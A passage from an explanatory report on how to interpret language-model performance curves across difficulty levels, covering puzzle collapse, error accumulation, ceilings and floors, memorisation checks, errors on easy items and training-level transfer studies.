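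Newer models reach higher difficulty levels but still collapse on some puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), all models solved levels 1 and 2 of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided a complete collapse at level 4. On a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, every model was perfect up to level 3, only Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at level 4, and none succeeded at level 5.

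*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested two more recent models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, with and without the ability to run code. The models had to discover a hidden rule one part at a time. At each step, the model receives the parts found so far and 32 examples, and has to identify the next part. It must first work out how the known parts affect each example, which takes about 240 small checks with 15 known parts and about 4,080 with 255. After that, identifying the next part is equally hard in both cases. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

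| Known parts | Sol 5.6 without code | Opus 4.8 without code | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

With code, the models wrote a program for the checks and a computer ran it. Koplow and colleagues also tested whether writing the program was enough, using two small Qwen3 models. After each model solved a step with code, they left its working program in the conversation but no longer let the model run it. The models could not carry out the correct method themselves, and identified the next part at most 0.4% of the time.

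Shojaee and colleagues object to allowing tools in such tests, comparing it to letting a student use software in an integration exam meant to test whether the student understands the method. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a model can work out by itself. The results with code are more relevant to someone who wants to know whether the model can do a job.

### Carrying out a known plan

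A task that needs no planning can separate execution from planning more cleanly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The list supplied all the knowledge the model needed, and the sequence of words supplied the plan.

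All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Its average accuracy per turn was therefore at most about 95.5%, well below its accuracy on the first turn. The models in this experiment answered without writing out any reasoning, but the researchers found the same trends with models that did.

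Accuracy fell from turn to turn, so the error rate was rising. This could be because the conversation was getting longer or because a model's earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested these explanations separately by rewriting the model's earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with over 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. Inserting mistakes lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, even for the largest models. Earlier mistakes did not affect Qwen3's reasoning versions, perhaps because they worked out each new turn without referring back to their previous answers.

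The researchers then asked models for the sum of many words in a single turn and measured the longest list each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, these results would mean about one error in 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models would then score over 99.8% on a test of single steps, too close together to show the 18-fold difference in length.

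Sinha and colleagues argue that the collapse in Apple's puzzles was also a failure of execution rather than an inability to reason. The experiment in which Shojaee and colleagues supplied the method fits this explanation. But Shojaee and colleagues count following a long series of logical steps as part of reasoning, so much of the disagreement is about what counts as reasoning. Adding up numbers is also simpler than most long tasks, which may allow several good plans and a chance to notice and fix mistakes.

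Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, varied the length of a Tower of Hanoi task while keeping the puzzle at ten disks. They gave the models a simple rule for choosing each move and asked for only the first c moves. They also labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy still collapsed as c increased.

A constant failure rate per step did not fit their results well. Raju and Netrapalli instead assume that small disturbances build up inside the model as the task gets longer, and that the output becomes wrong once their total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When there are two such directions, it simplifies to:

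chance of success = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²))

If both formulas give a 50% chance of success at 100 moves, they differ at other lengths as follows:

| Moves | Constant failure rate | Raju and Netrapalli's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

Success stays near 100% for longer than it would with a constant failure rate and then falls more steeply, so it can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. METR's curves show the opposite pattern, falling sooner and more gradually than they would with a constant failure rate, probably because METR's tasks vary widely in kind, while the moves in a Tower of Hanoi are all alike.

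The formula fitted most of the results from eight repetitive tasks and three models, about 200,000 prompts in all. This is good evidence that errors accumulate, but weaker evidence about how they do so, because a version in which the disturbances build up more slowly fitted about equally well.

Evaluators can also ask for more detail about each step. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and has the model write down every move and the resulting position. If the model picks the wrong move, it has failed to apply the strategy. If it picks the right move but records the wrong position, it has failed to update the position correctly.

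### When a familiar pattern stops working

Raju and Netrapalli's formula failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added two long numbers. The model's accuracy rose and fell erratically with the length of the numbers. The researchers suspected that it was using different methods at different lengths, so they wrote instructions that made it work through the digits in a fixed way. Its results then followed the formula. A curve may have a bump or a sudden drop where a model switches methods, and the model might do better at that length with a method it already uses at other lengths.

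Contamination can also make a curve fall more steeply if it is concentrated in a benchmark's easy levels. Shojaee and colleagues compared results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 edition, which suggests it was slightly easier, but models scored lower. The researchers suspect contamination, since the 2024 problems had been online for longer.

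The researchers also suggest that familiarity explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four moves in River Crossing. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard example in programming courses, while large River Crossing puzzles are probably rare online. Lawsen argues instead that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, because each Tower of Hanoi move follows from a simple rule while other puzzles require a search. Comparing two different puzzles can't show which explanation is right. A better test is to change the names or wording within one puzzle, which leaves the work the same but makes a memorised solution less useful.

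### Random and systematic failures

A model with a 50% success rate at a hard level may solve each item half the time, or it may solve the same half of the items every time. An evaluator has to run the model several times on each item to find out which.

Repeated attempts can correct random failures. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right in 90% of independent attempts, the majority answer from three attempts is right 97% of the time. More attempts won't help if the model always gives the same wrong answer. Accumulated slips tend to produce random failures, while a missing ability or an output limit tends to make the model fail the same item every time.

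Both kinds of failure are common. METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 showed many systematic failures. By contrast, Gull and colleagues' engineering benchmark has 150 templates with 15 versions each, and no model failed every version of more than five templates. The share of templates on which a model solved every version ranged from 31% to 90%. The weaker models could therefore solve nearly every type of problem, but much less reliably than the stronger ones.

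Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error is random. They divide the error into bias, which is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance, which is how much its results differ from run to run:

error = bias² + variance

They call the share of the error that comes from variance its incoherence. For a task with a simple pass or fail, we can score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. If the success rate is p, then bias² is (1 − p)², variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to the failure rate, 1 − p. The two models with a 50% success rate then come out as follows:

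| | Always solves the same half | Solves every item half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Incoherence | 0% | 50% |

The second model's results are as random as possible, but its incoherence is only 50% because its average result is still halfway between failure and success.

The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about how an AI system should behave. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probability the model gave each option. For software, they recorded which automatic checks each repair passed.

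Models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, though about as accurate. Differences between questions therefore can't be the whole explanation, but this doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence. A model may reason for longer because it is already wavering between answers, and incoherence fell slightly when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget.

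Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend there was noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that scale alone is unlikely to make errors consistent. They suggest that failures of future AI systems may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

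That last step goes well beyond the measurements. A model that always picks the same wrong option in a science test may have learned a false fact, so low incoherence isn't evidence of a goal. The measure can also miss differences between failures. If a model writes a different faulty program on every run but all the programs fail the same checks, its failures count as perfectly consistent.

Incoherence can also rise without a model becoming more erratic. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its incoherence is 25%. If these fall to 0.02 and 0.08 in a larger model, its incoherence is 80%, even though its answers vary less and its total error has dropped from 0.40 to 0.10.

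## What flat and rising curves can mean

A flat curve may mean that a model's ability covers every level in the test. It may also mean that the scores are at the ceiling or the floor, that the difficulty labels poorly reflect what models find hard, or that the model has memorised the items.

The height of a flat curve helps to narrow down its cause. Near 100%, the likely causes are broad ability, a ceiling or memorised items, while a curve near the guessing rate suggests a floor. At a level in between, such as 60%, poor labels are a plausible cause, though the model may also have the patchy ability that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call low generality.

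### Flat near 100%

Performance curves on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, went from falling to flat within months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The current version has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

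Tier 4 used to be out of reach for most models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The tiers also separated easier from harder problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which is the score that 40 right answers on the 41 Tier 4 problems Epoch AI has kept private would give. Tier 4 therefore can't show how much better a later model is than Astra.

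Claude Fable 5's flat curve probably means that Tier 4 was not much harder for it than the other tiers. A ceiling doesn't fully explain the curve, because a score of 87% leaves room for a drop. By the logistic formula, if Tier 4 were one unit harder, the model would have scored about 71% on it. That drop of about 16 points would probably have been visible, because the margin of error for the difference between the two rates is about 11 points.

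Faulty problems can also lower the highest achievable score well below 100%. Epoch AI's June update corrected errors in 42% of the original problems. If all of those errors had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the original version, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would have been close to the maximum. If errors were more common in some tiers than in others, they would also have changed the shape of the curve.

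The surest test for a ceiling is to add harder items and see whether the curve falls at the new levels. A test that takes less work is to define success more strictly. Suppose a model solves 99% of easy items and 97% of hard ones in single attempts. If an item counts only when the model solves it in all eight independent attempts, the rates become 92% and 78%, and the gap grows from 2 points to 14. This works only if failures are random, since a model that always fails the same 3% of hard items would still score 97% on them.

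A score at the ceiling is not evidence against broad ability. Unless Astra has seen the problems before, it can evidently do nearly everything that Tier 4 requires. An evaluator can confirm that a model's ability covers every level by writing new problems at each one and checking that the success rate stays high.

### Flat near the guessing rate

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, tested eight models on professional practice in teaching, dietetics and caregiving. Each field had 600 multiple-choice questions at each of four Bloom levels. On the teaching questions, Mixtral-8×7B scored 20.6% at both Remember and Understand, 19.9% at Apply and 21.3% at Analyse. The questions had five options, so guessing would give 20%. The flat curve therefore doesn't show which kinds of thinking the model can manage.

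An evaluator can confirm a floor by adding easier items. If the model scores above the guessing rate on these, the original items were too hard for it. If it doesn't, the evaluator should read the model's answers, since a model that picks the same letter every time also scores close to 20%. Mixtral averaged 55% on the dietetics questions and 68% on the caregiving ones, so a general inability to answer such questions can't explain its teaching results.

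A score clearly below the guessing rate needs another explanation. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model that Chen and colleagues also tested, got 6.5% of the teaching questions right at the Understand level. Random guessing would almost never produce such a low score on 600 questions. Llama may have written answers that the marking program couldn't read, or it may have consistently chosen one of the wrong options.

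### When the labels are the problem

*AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models on 150 multiple-choice questions on Arabic grammar, word formation, spelling, sentence structure and reading comprehension. Three annotators rated each question as easy, medium or hard, and each question received the majority rating. The models' median accuracy was 58% on easy questions, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 58%, 50% and 73% on the same three levels.

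Zbib and colleagues conclude that people and models find different questions difficult. This fits the weak agreement that Kordi and colleagues found between human and model difficulty. But the hard level has only 26 questions, each worth almost four points, so the rise in the median from 50% to 54% amounts to a single question. Testing 35 models doesn't solve this problem, because they all answered the same 26 questions. Qwen3-8B-Base's rise of 23 points from medium to hard barely exceeds the margin of error of about 20 points, and it is a striking case picked from 35 models.

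The selection of questions may also have flattened the curve. Before the annotators rated difficulty, native speakers without specialist training reviewed the questions, and the researchers kept only those these speakers found challenging. The questions rated easy may therefore be easy only compared with the rest of a fairly difficult set.

The benchmark's strongest models scored 76% on easy questions and 69% on hard ones, and Zbib and colleagues take this small drop as a sign of robust generalisation. With so few questions, the true change could be anything from a 28-point drop to a 14-point rise. Even a precise result would show only that the models do well on questions that annotators call hard, not that their ability carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

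A larger benchmark gave a similar result. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulations. Easy questions require finding one fact in a passage, medium ones require combining clauses or doing a calculation, and hard ones involve several regulations or complex arithmetic. Accuracy fell at each step from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models. If the labels were unrelated to difficulty, about one in six models, or two of the twelve, would still show this pattern by chance.

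The questions do differ in difficulty for models. All twelve models answered the same 143 questions correctly. If every question had been equally hard and the models' errors independent, that number would have been only about 28. The type of task affected accuracy much more consistently than the difficulty label did. Average accuracy was 92% for deciding whether two passages contradict each other, 84% for interpreting rules, 78% for questions about dates and sequences, and 67% for numerical reasoning.

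A program that always answered "No" would score 85% on the contradiction questions, because "No" is the right answer to 53 of the 62, so the 92% is less impressive than it looks. These questions always involve passages from two different regulations, so many may have ended up in the hard level. If so, they would have raised the hard end of every curve, because they are easy to guess correctly.

Even a curve that falls as expected can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the steepest of the three steady declines, from 83% to 69%, under a scoring rule that compared each answer with a reference text. Its overall accuracy was 76% by that rule but 95% when another language model judged the answers. The judge was a small model that makes mistakes, but the difference suggests that much of the decline could come from how Gemini wrote its answers.

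When a curve is flat, sorting the same items by how often other models fail them can reveal a fall in performance that the original labels did not show, as with the hypothetical model Flat. If the curve stays flat, the model's failures may be random or may not resemble those of other models.

### Altered items

If a model has memorised the items at every level, its curve will be high and flat, as it would be with real ability. Evaluators can distinguish memorisation from ability by altering the items so that a memorised answer no longer helps.

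The mildest change is to the names in a problem, such as replacing apples with pears. If accuracy drops, success depended on the wording. Changing the numbers makes a memorised answer useless, but the new numbers have to be about as easy to work with as the old ones, since 23 × 10 is easier than 23 × 17. Changing the structure can also make a memorised method useless. For example, instead of asking for the price after a discount, the question could give the reduced price and ask for the original. The altered question may also be harder, so a drop in accuracy is not necessarily due to memorisation.

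Comparing scores on original and altered items is most useful when done separately for each difficulty level. Suppose a model scores 90%, 88% and 86% on the original easy, medium and hard items, but 88%, 70% and 45% on altered versions that require the same work. The original curve was flat because the model remembered many of the harder items. If the altered scores were 88%, 86% and 84%, memorisation would be an unlikely explanation for the flat curve.

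Two benchmarks made such tests well known. GSM-Symbolic (2024) turned GSM8K's school word problems into templates and generated versions with different names and numbers. Models generally did worse when the numbers changed. MATH-Perturb (2025) altered competition problems from the top level of MATH. The original method still worked in some versions but not in others, and models did markedly worse when they needed a new one. Because all its problems came from one level, MATH-Perturb can't show whether memorisation had flattened a curve.

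Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, alter programming tasks in several stages, starting with small changes and moving to progressively larger ones that a person would still ignore. They measure a model's sensitivity as the biggest drop in its score between neighbouring stages. A model whose score goes from 90% to 88%, 45% and 40% has a sensitivity of 0.43, while one that goes from 90% to 80%, 70% and 60% has a sensitivity of 0.10. The idea is that performance drops abruptly when a model has memorised the material and gradually when it relies on general patterns.

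Across eight programming models and 19 benchmarks, sensitivity ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.8. It was low on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two collections of software faults that researchers had often suspected were in the models' training data. High sensitivity doesn't prove memorisation, because, as Djiré and colleagues note, a model may also fail on the altered task if it never learned the underlying pattern well enough. The models they tested, such as StarCoder and CodeLlama, are several generations old.

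*A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test for abstract puzzles, in which the model must work out a rule from examples of a transformation and apply it to a new input. The test changes the symbols in a puzzle but keeps the rule the same. A model that has found the rule should do equally well with either set of symbols.

### Memorisation without altered items

If a model relies on memory, it should do better on items that are common in its training data. Sato (2026) tested this in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* by having seven sizes of Qwen2.5 multiply every pair of numbers from 1 to 99 without showing any working. The correlation between success and how often a multiplication appears in a large collection of web text was 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest.

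Multiplications that involve carrying a digit are harder for anyone who works them out step by step. Carrying lowered the smaller models' chances of success less than the larger models', relative to how well each did overall, even though the smaller models were worse at multiplication. One would expect this if the smaller models were recalling answers. The evidence is indirect, because the correlation of 0.27 is weak and common multiplications tend to have small numbers, which are easier by any method.

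Evaluators can also compare a model's results on items its developer had access to with its results on items the developer didn't. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions. On the original version of Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those Epoch AI had kept back. On Tiers 1 to 3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The Tier 4 result is the opposite of what memorisation would produce, but with only 48 problems, the comparison could easily miss a modest effect.

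Items newer than the training data provide another check. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. On a version that used only vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, it scored 39%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. OpenAI made the new version because of concerns that exposure to older vulnerabilities had affected the scores, and the large drops are consistent with that. But the new vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit. To rule that out, an evaluator would have to match old and new items for difficulty, for example by how long each takes a human expert.

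### Curves that rise

A rising curve can come from chance or from different guessing rates at different levels, as in the Arabic and Indian benchmarks. Contaminated hard items or faulty answer keys at the easy level would also produce one. Sometimes the items that look harder are actually easier.

Ma and colleagues found that more complex inputs can make a puzzle simpler. One of their rules rearranges the symbols in a row. It turns ABCDE into ADBEC, which shows where every letter went. It turns AAAAB into AAABA, which shows only where the B went and would also fit a rule that swaps the last two letters. The row with five different letters contains more information, which makes the rule easier to find. An evaluator who measured difficulty by input complexity could therefore get a rising curve from a model that reasons well.

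Chen and colleagues' benchmark has a similar problem. Each question describes a situation in which somebody fails to follow a recommended practice, such as a teacher who never quizzes students on earlier material. The model has to pick the relevant practice from a list. All four versions of a question have the same scenario and the same correct practice, and only the question and the wording of the options change. These are the averages of the eight models' scores:

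| Field | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 62% | 56% | 49% | 74% |
| Dietetics | 67% | 56% | 62% | 58% |
| Caregiving | 67% | 73% | 72% | 81% |

Analyse was the easiest level in two of the three fields, although it is the highest of the four. Chen and colleagues see this as a difference between how models and people reason. The wording of the options may be a simpler explanation. At the Remember level, an option only states the practice. At the Analyse level, it also lists an advantage and a disadvantage, which gives the model more to match against the scenario. Asking all four questions with identical options would show how much of the rise comes from these extra clues. Testing people on the same questions would show whether they also find the Analyse versions easier.

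### Errors on easy items

A model's accuracy can fall as difficulty rises, as expected, and still be too low on easy items for anyone to rely on it there. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a range of difficulty in which models never fail. The team, which shares members with the ADeLe team, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five types of task.

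| Task | Example | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add 24427 and 7120 | Number of carried digits |
| Anagrams | Unscramble "efe" to form a word | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within 27 km of Toronto | How little known the city is |
| Science | Multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human difficulty ratings |
| Transformations | Extract the domain from an email address | Length of the input and output, and how much the text changes |

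To put these measures on one scale, the researchers asked people to estimate how likely a person was to fail each item. The resulting difficulty score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of people expected to fail. The anagram "efe" has a difficulty of 18, and the sum in the table 35.

Accuracy generally fell as difficulty rose, so human expectations were a useful guide to where the models would fail. But the models also failed on some of the easiest items. After allowing for guessing, no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level of any task. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier questions.

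Improvement mainly on harder items flattens the curve. If a model's accuracy on easy, medium and hard items rises from 85%, 50% and 10% to 86%, 70% and 45%, the model has become much more capable, but its users still have to check the easy answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers may have caused this pattern by giving more weight to difficult examples in training, though they did not test this.

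The study also recorded whether each failed attempt was a wrong answer or no answer. Both lower the performance curve equally, but a missing answer is easier to notice. Later models avoided far fewer questions than early ones and gave plausible wrong answers instead. People checking the models' answers reliably caught mistakes only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple.

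The five tasks differ in what counts as easy. The question about Toronto has a difficulty of 92, although Toronto is a well-known city, so even the easiest geography questions may be hard for most people. Errors on those questions are weaker evidence of a problem than errors on three-letter anagrams. The difficulty scores also reflect how often people expected others to fail rather than how often people actually failed.

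### Later tests of the easy range

In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that the mismatch between what people and models find difficult might shrink over time, according to Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. The 2024 study found no sign of this, but the models it tested did not use tools or reason at length before answering.

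Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected examples from newer models, including some that reason at length. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". These examples show that the problem still occurred, but they don't show how often, because the researchers picked them as illustrations.

Sato ran a more systematic test, increasing the problem size one step at a time and trying every possible item at each size until the model made a mistake. The largest size with no mistakes is the model's zero-error horizon. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, had to give only the answer and could not use tools.

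| Task | Zero-error horizon | First mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two numbers | Numbers up to 126 | 127 × 82 = 10,314 (should be 10,414) |
| Say whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s | 4 digits | 11000 is odd |
| Say whether a string of brackets is balanced | 10 brackets | A string of 11 is balanced |
| Find how few colours a network needs if linked points must differ | 4 points | A five-point network needs 3 colours (should be 2) |

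GPT-5.2 therefore had an error-free range, but its size varied greatly between tasks. The model got all 15,876 multiplications of numbers up to 126 right, yet failed on a string of five digits. Someone who had seen only the multiplications would be unlikely to expect that failure. Sato also gave a bracket question to the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering, and it often failed too.

Larger versions of Qwen2.5 had a wider error-free range, unlike the larger models in the 2024 study. The horizon for multiplication was 22 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 33 for the 32-billion model and 42 for the 72-billion model. The two largest models had the same average accuracy, 98.6%, on all multiplications up to 99 × 99, so the average did not show that their errors began at different difficulty levels.

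The results depend on how the request is worded. Across five wordings, the 14-billion-parameter model's horizon ranged from 26 to 43. A single mistake can also lower the horizon sharply. A model that made one mistake in every 10,000 multiplications, scattered at random, would have only about a one in five chance of reaching 126. The horizon is useful as a warning, but it is a poor summary of overall ability.

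### Solving the hard version but not the easy one

Errors on easy items and successes on hard ones may involve different skills. A stricter comparison pairs each hard item with a simpler version of it. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) introduces ConsisEval, a benchmark of such pairs. Its consistency score is the chance that a model solves the easy item, given that it has solved the hard one. GPT-4 had the highest score, 92.2%. The model's failures included misreading the question and being distracted by irrelevant information.

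A consistency score is hard to interpret without the model's success rates on easy and hard items. If a model solves 90% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, and the two sets of results are unrelated, its consistency score will be 90%. Even if every easy failure occurred in a pair whose hard item the model solved, the score would still be 80%. A high score therefore shows that success on hard items predicts success on easy ones only if it is clearly above the model's overall success rate on easy items.

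Repeating the easy item of an inconsistent pair shows whether the failure was random. If the model fails every time, something in the easy version, such as an irrelevant number, may be misleading it.

Some failures on easy problems may come from how a model approaches them. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) looked for a pattern in models' internal activity that corresponds to difficulty as people judge it. Pushing the activity towards "easy" made the models' answers shorter and more accurate, and made one small mathematics model less likely to get stuck repeating itself. This suggests that some errors come from overlong solutions rather than a missing ability, but it doesn't show that overlong solutions are why models fail on easy problems after solving hard ones.

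Chen and colleagues used a related method to test whether success at one Bloom level predicts success at another. A model was 87% to 100% likely to succeed at another level after succeeding at one, compared with 0% to 34% after failing. They conclude that the levels are connected, as they are for human learners, but that models don't move through them step by step.

These percentages can't describe individual scenarios. GPT-4o solved 71% of the teaching questions at Remember and 48% at Apply, so it solved the Apply version of at most 68% of the scenarios where it solved the Remember version. The percentages may instead describe larger groups, such as all the scenarios about one practice. Some connection is also inevitable, because a model that recognises the practice in a scenario has an advantage in all four versions.

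The ordinary success rates are better evidence against a step-by-step hierarchy. DeepSeek-V3 solved 70% of the teaching questions at Remember and 90% at Analyse, so for at least 20% of the scenarios it must have solved the Analyse version but failed the Remember version. This should almost never happen if analysing a scenario requires the skill that the Remember question tests.

### Finding the cause of a shape

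The table lists the main causes of each shape and a test for each cause. More than one cause can apply to the same curve.

| Shape | Possible cause | Deciding test and the result that supports the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, near 100% | The ability covers every level | Write new items at each level; success stays high |
| Flat, near 100% | Ceiling | Add harder items, or require several correct attempts; a fall appears |
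| Flat and high | Memorised items | Use altered items or matched newer ones; success drops |
| Flat, near the guessing rate | Floor | Add easier items; success rises above guessing |
| Flat, in between | Labels don't track difficulty for models | Sort the items by other models' failures; the curve falls |
| Flat, in between | Patchy ability | Split the items by subject or skill; some parts are high and others low |
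| Rising | Too few items | Add items at each level; the rise disappears |
| Rising | More clues or easier guessing at the hard levels | Use the same format at every level; the rise disappears |
| Rising | Faulty easy items | Correct the answer keys; success on easy items goes up |
| Rising | Memorised hard items | Alter items at every level; success drops most at the hard levels |
| Falling, with errors on the easiest items | Random slips | Repeat the easy items; the model usually succeeds |
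| Falling, with errors on the easiest items | A specific weakness | Repeat and reword the easy items; the same failures return |

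## Training at one level and testing at another

A performance curve shows what a trained model can do at each difficulty level, but not how it learned to do it. A model that solves 90% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones may have trained on thousands of both, or it may have trained only on easy ones and generalized to the hard ones. Outsiders seldom know what a model's training data contained, so they can't tell from the curve which of these happened.

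Researchers can measure how training at one difficulty level affects performance at others by making several copies of a model, training each copy further on items from a single level, and testing every copy on all levels. The results form a grid, with a row for each training level and a column for each test level.

A score in the grid is hard to interpret without the scores of the original model and of a copy trained at the tested level. Suppose the original model solves 40% of hard items, a copy trained on easy items solves 55%, and a copy trained on hard items solves 60%. Training on easy items then raised the score by 15 percentage points, compared with 20 for training on hard items. If the original model had already solved 55%, the easy-trained copy's 55% would show no transfer from easy to hard items.

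Most of these experiments use one of two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers, often including the steps that lead to them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program grades them, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

### The early disagreement

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, turned the comparison above into a formula:

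share recovered = (easy-trained − original) / (hard-trained − original)

All three scores are success rates on hard items, so the share in the example is 15 / 20, or 75%. Hase and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-2-70b on school science, college science, trivia and word problems. They split the questions into easy and hard using six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. The share recovered ranged from 70% to 100%.

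The model saw only eight or ten examples in its prompt, or trained on only 160 items. That is too little to teach college physics, and the researchers' explanation is that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. The effect weakened when the examples were further below the test level. On college science questions, the share fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade examples.

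Kordi and colleagues summarise other studies that reached different conclusions. The study that introduced ConsisEval, the benchmark of paired easy and hard items, found that hard data made models more consistent than easy data did. A 2025 study that used reinforcement learning got the best results from the hardest examples. A 2024 study found that training helped most at the difficulty level of the training data and less at levels further away.

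### Ten levels, one at a time

Kordi and colleagues suspected that coarse splits and human labels had caused some of the confusion. They divided each of six datasets into ten equal-sized difficulty levels, using difficulty values they had estimated from thousands of models' results. They then fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one level at a time.

Gains were mostly confined to neighbouring levels. On MMLU-Pro's academic questions, copies of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained on the easiest level did well on the next few levels, but their scores fell quickly from about the middle of the scale, and some ended up worse than the original model. On BBH's mixed reasoning tasks, training on the hardest levels lowered scores on the easy ones. On ARC's school science questions, training at any level barely changed scores at the others. On GSM8K's word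 problems, gains transferred moderately between levels for the Qwen models but hardly at all for the Llama models.

If success on hard problems doesn't ensure success on easy ones, a benchmark of only very hard problems can't establish that a model will solve easy ones. Kordi and colleagues draw this conclusion for competition mathematics.

Their grid lacks a same-level comparison, however, because they trained on every item in a level and had none left to test what a copy had learned there. ARC's near-zero results could therefore mean that skills didn't carry over, or that the training taught the models nothing. Some levels were also small, with only about 76 items each in MuSR, the set of puzzles in long stories. The researchers had set aside two other datasets because fewer than 55 items per level produced no visible learning.

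The training text can also make a fine-tuned model score lower than the original. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model got markedly worse, so they had to replace those solutions with correct ones in the style of Qwen or Llama models. The mathematics had not changed, so the harm must have come from how the solutions were written.

### The oracle performance gap

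Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, a different team from the one with the Bloom-level benchmark, started from another question: how much does it help a model to train on the test itself? They call a copy that has done so an oracle, and compare it with a copy that trained on the benchmark's ordinary training set:

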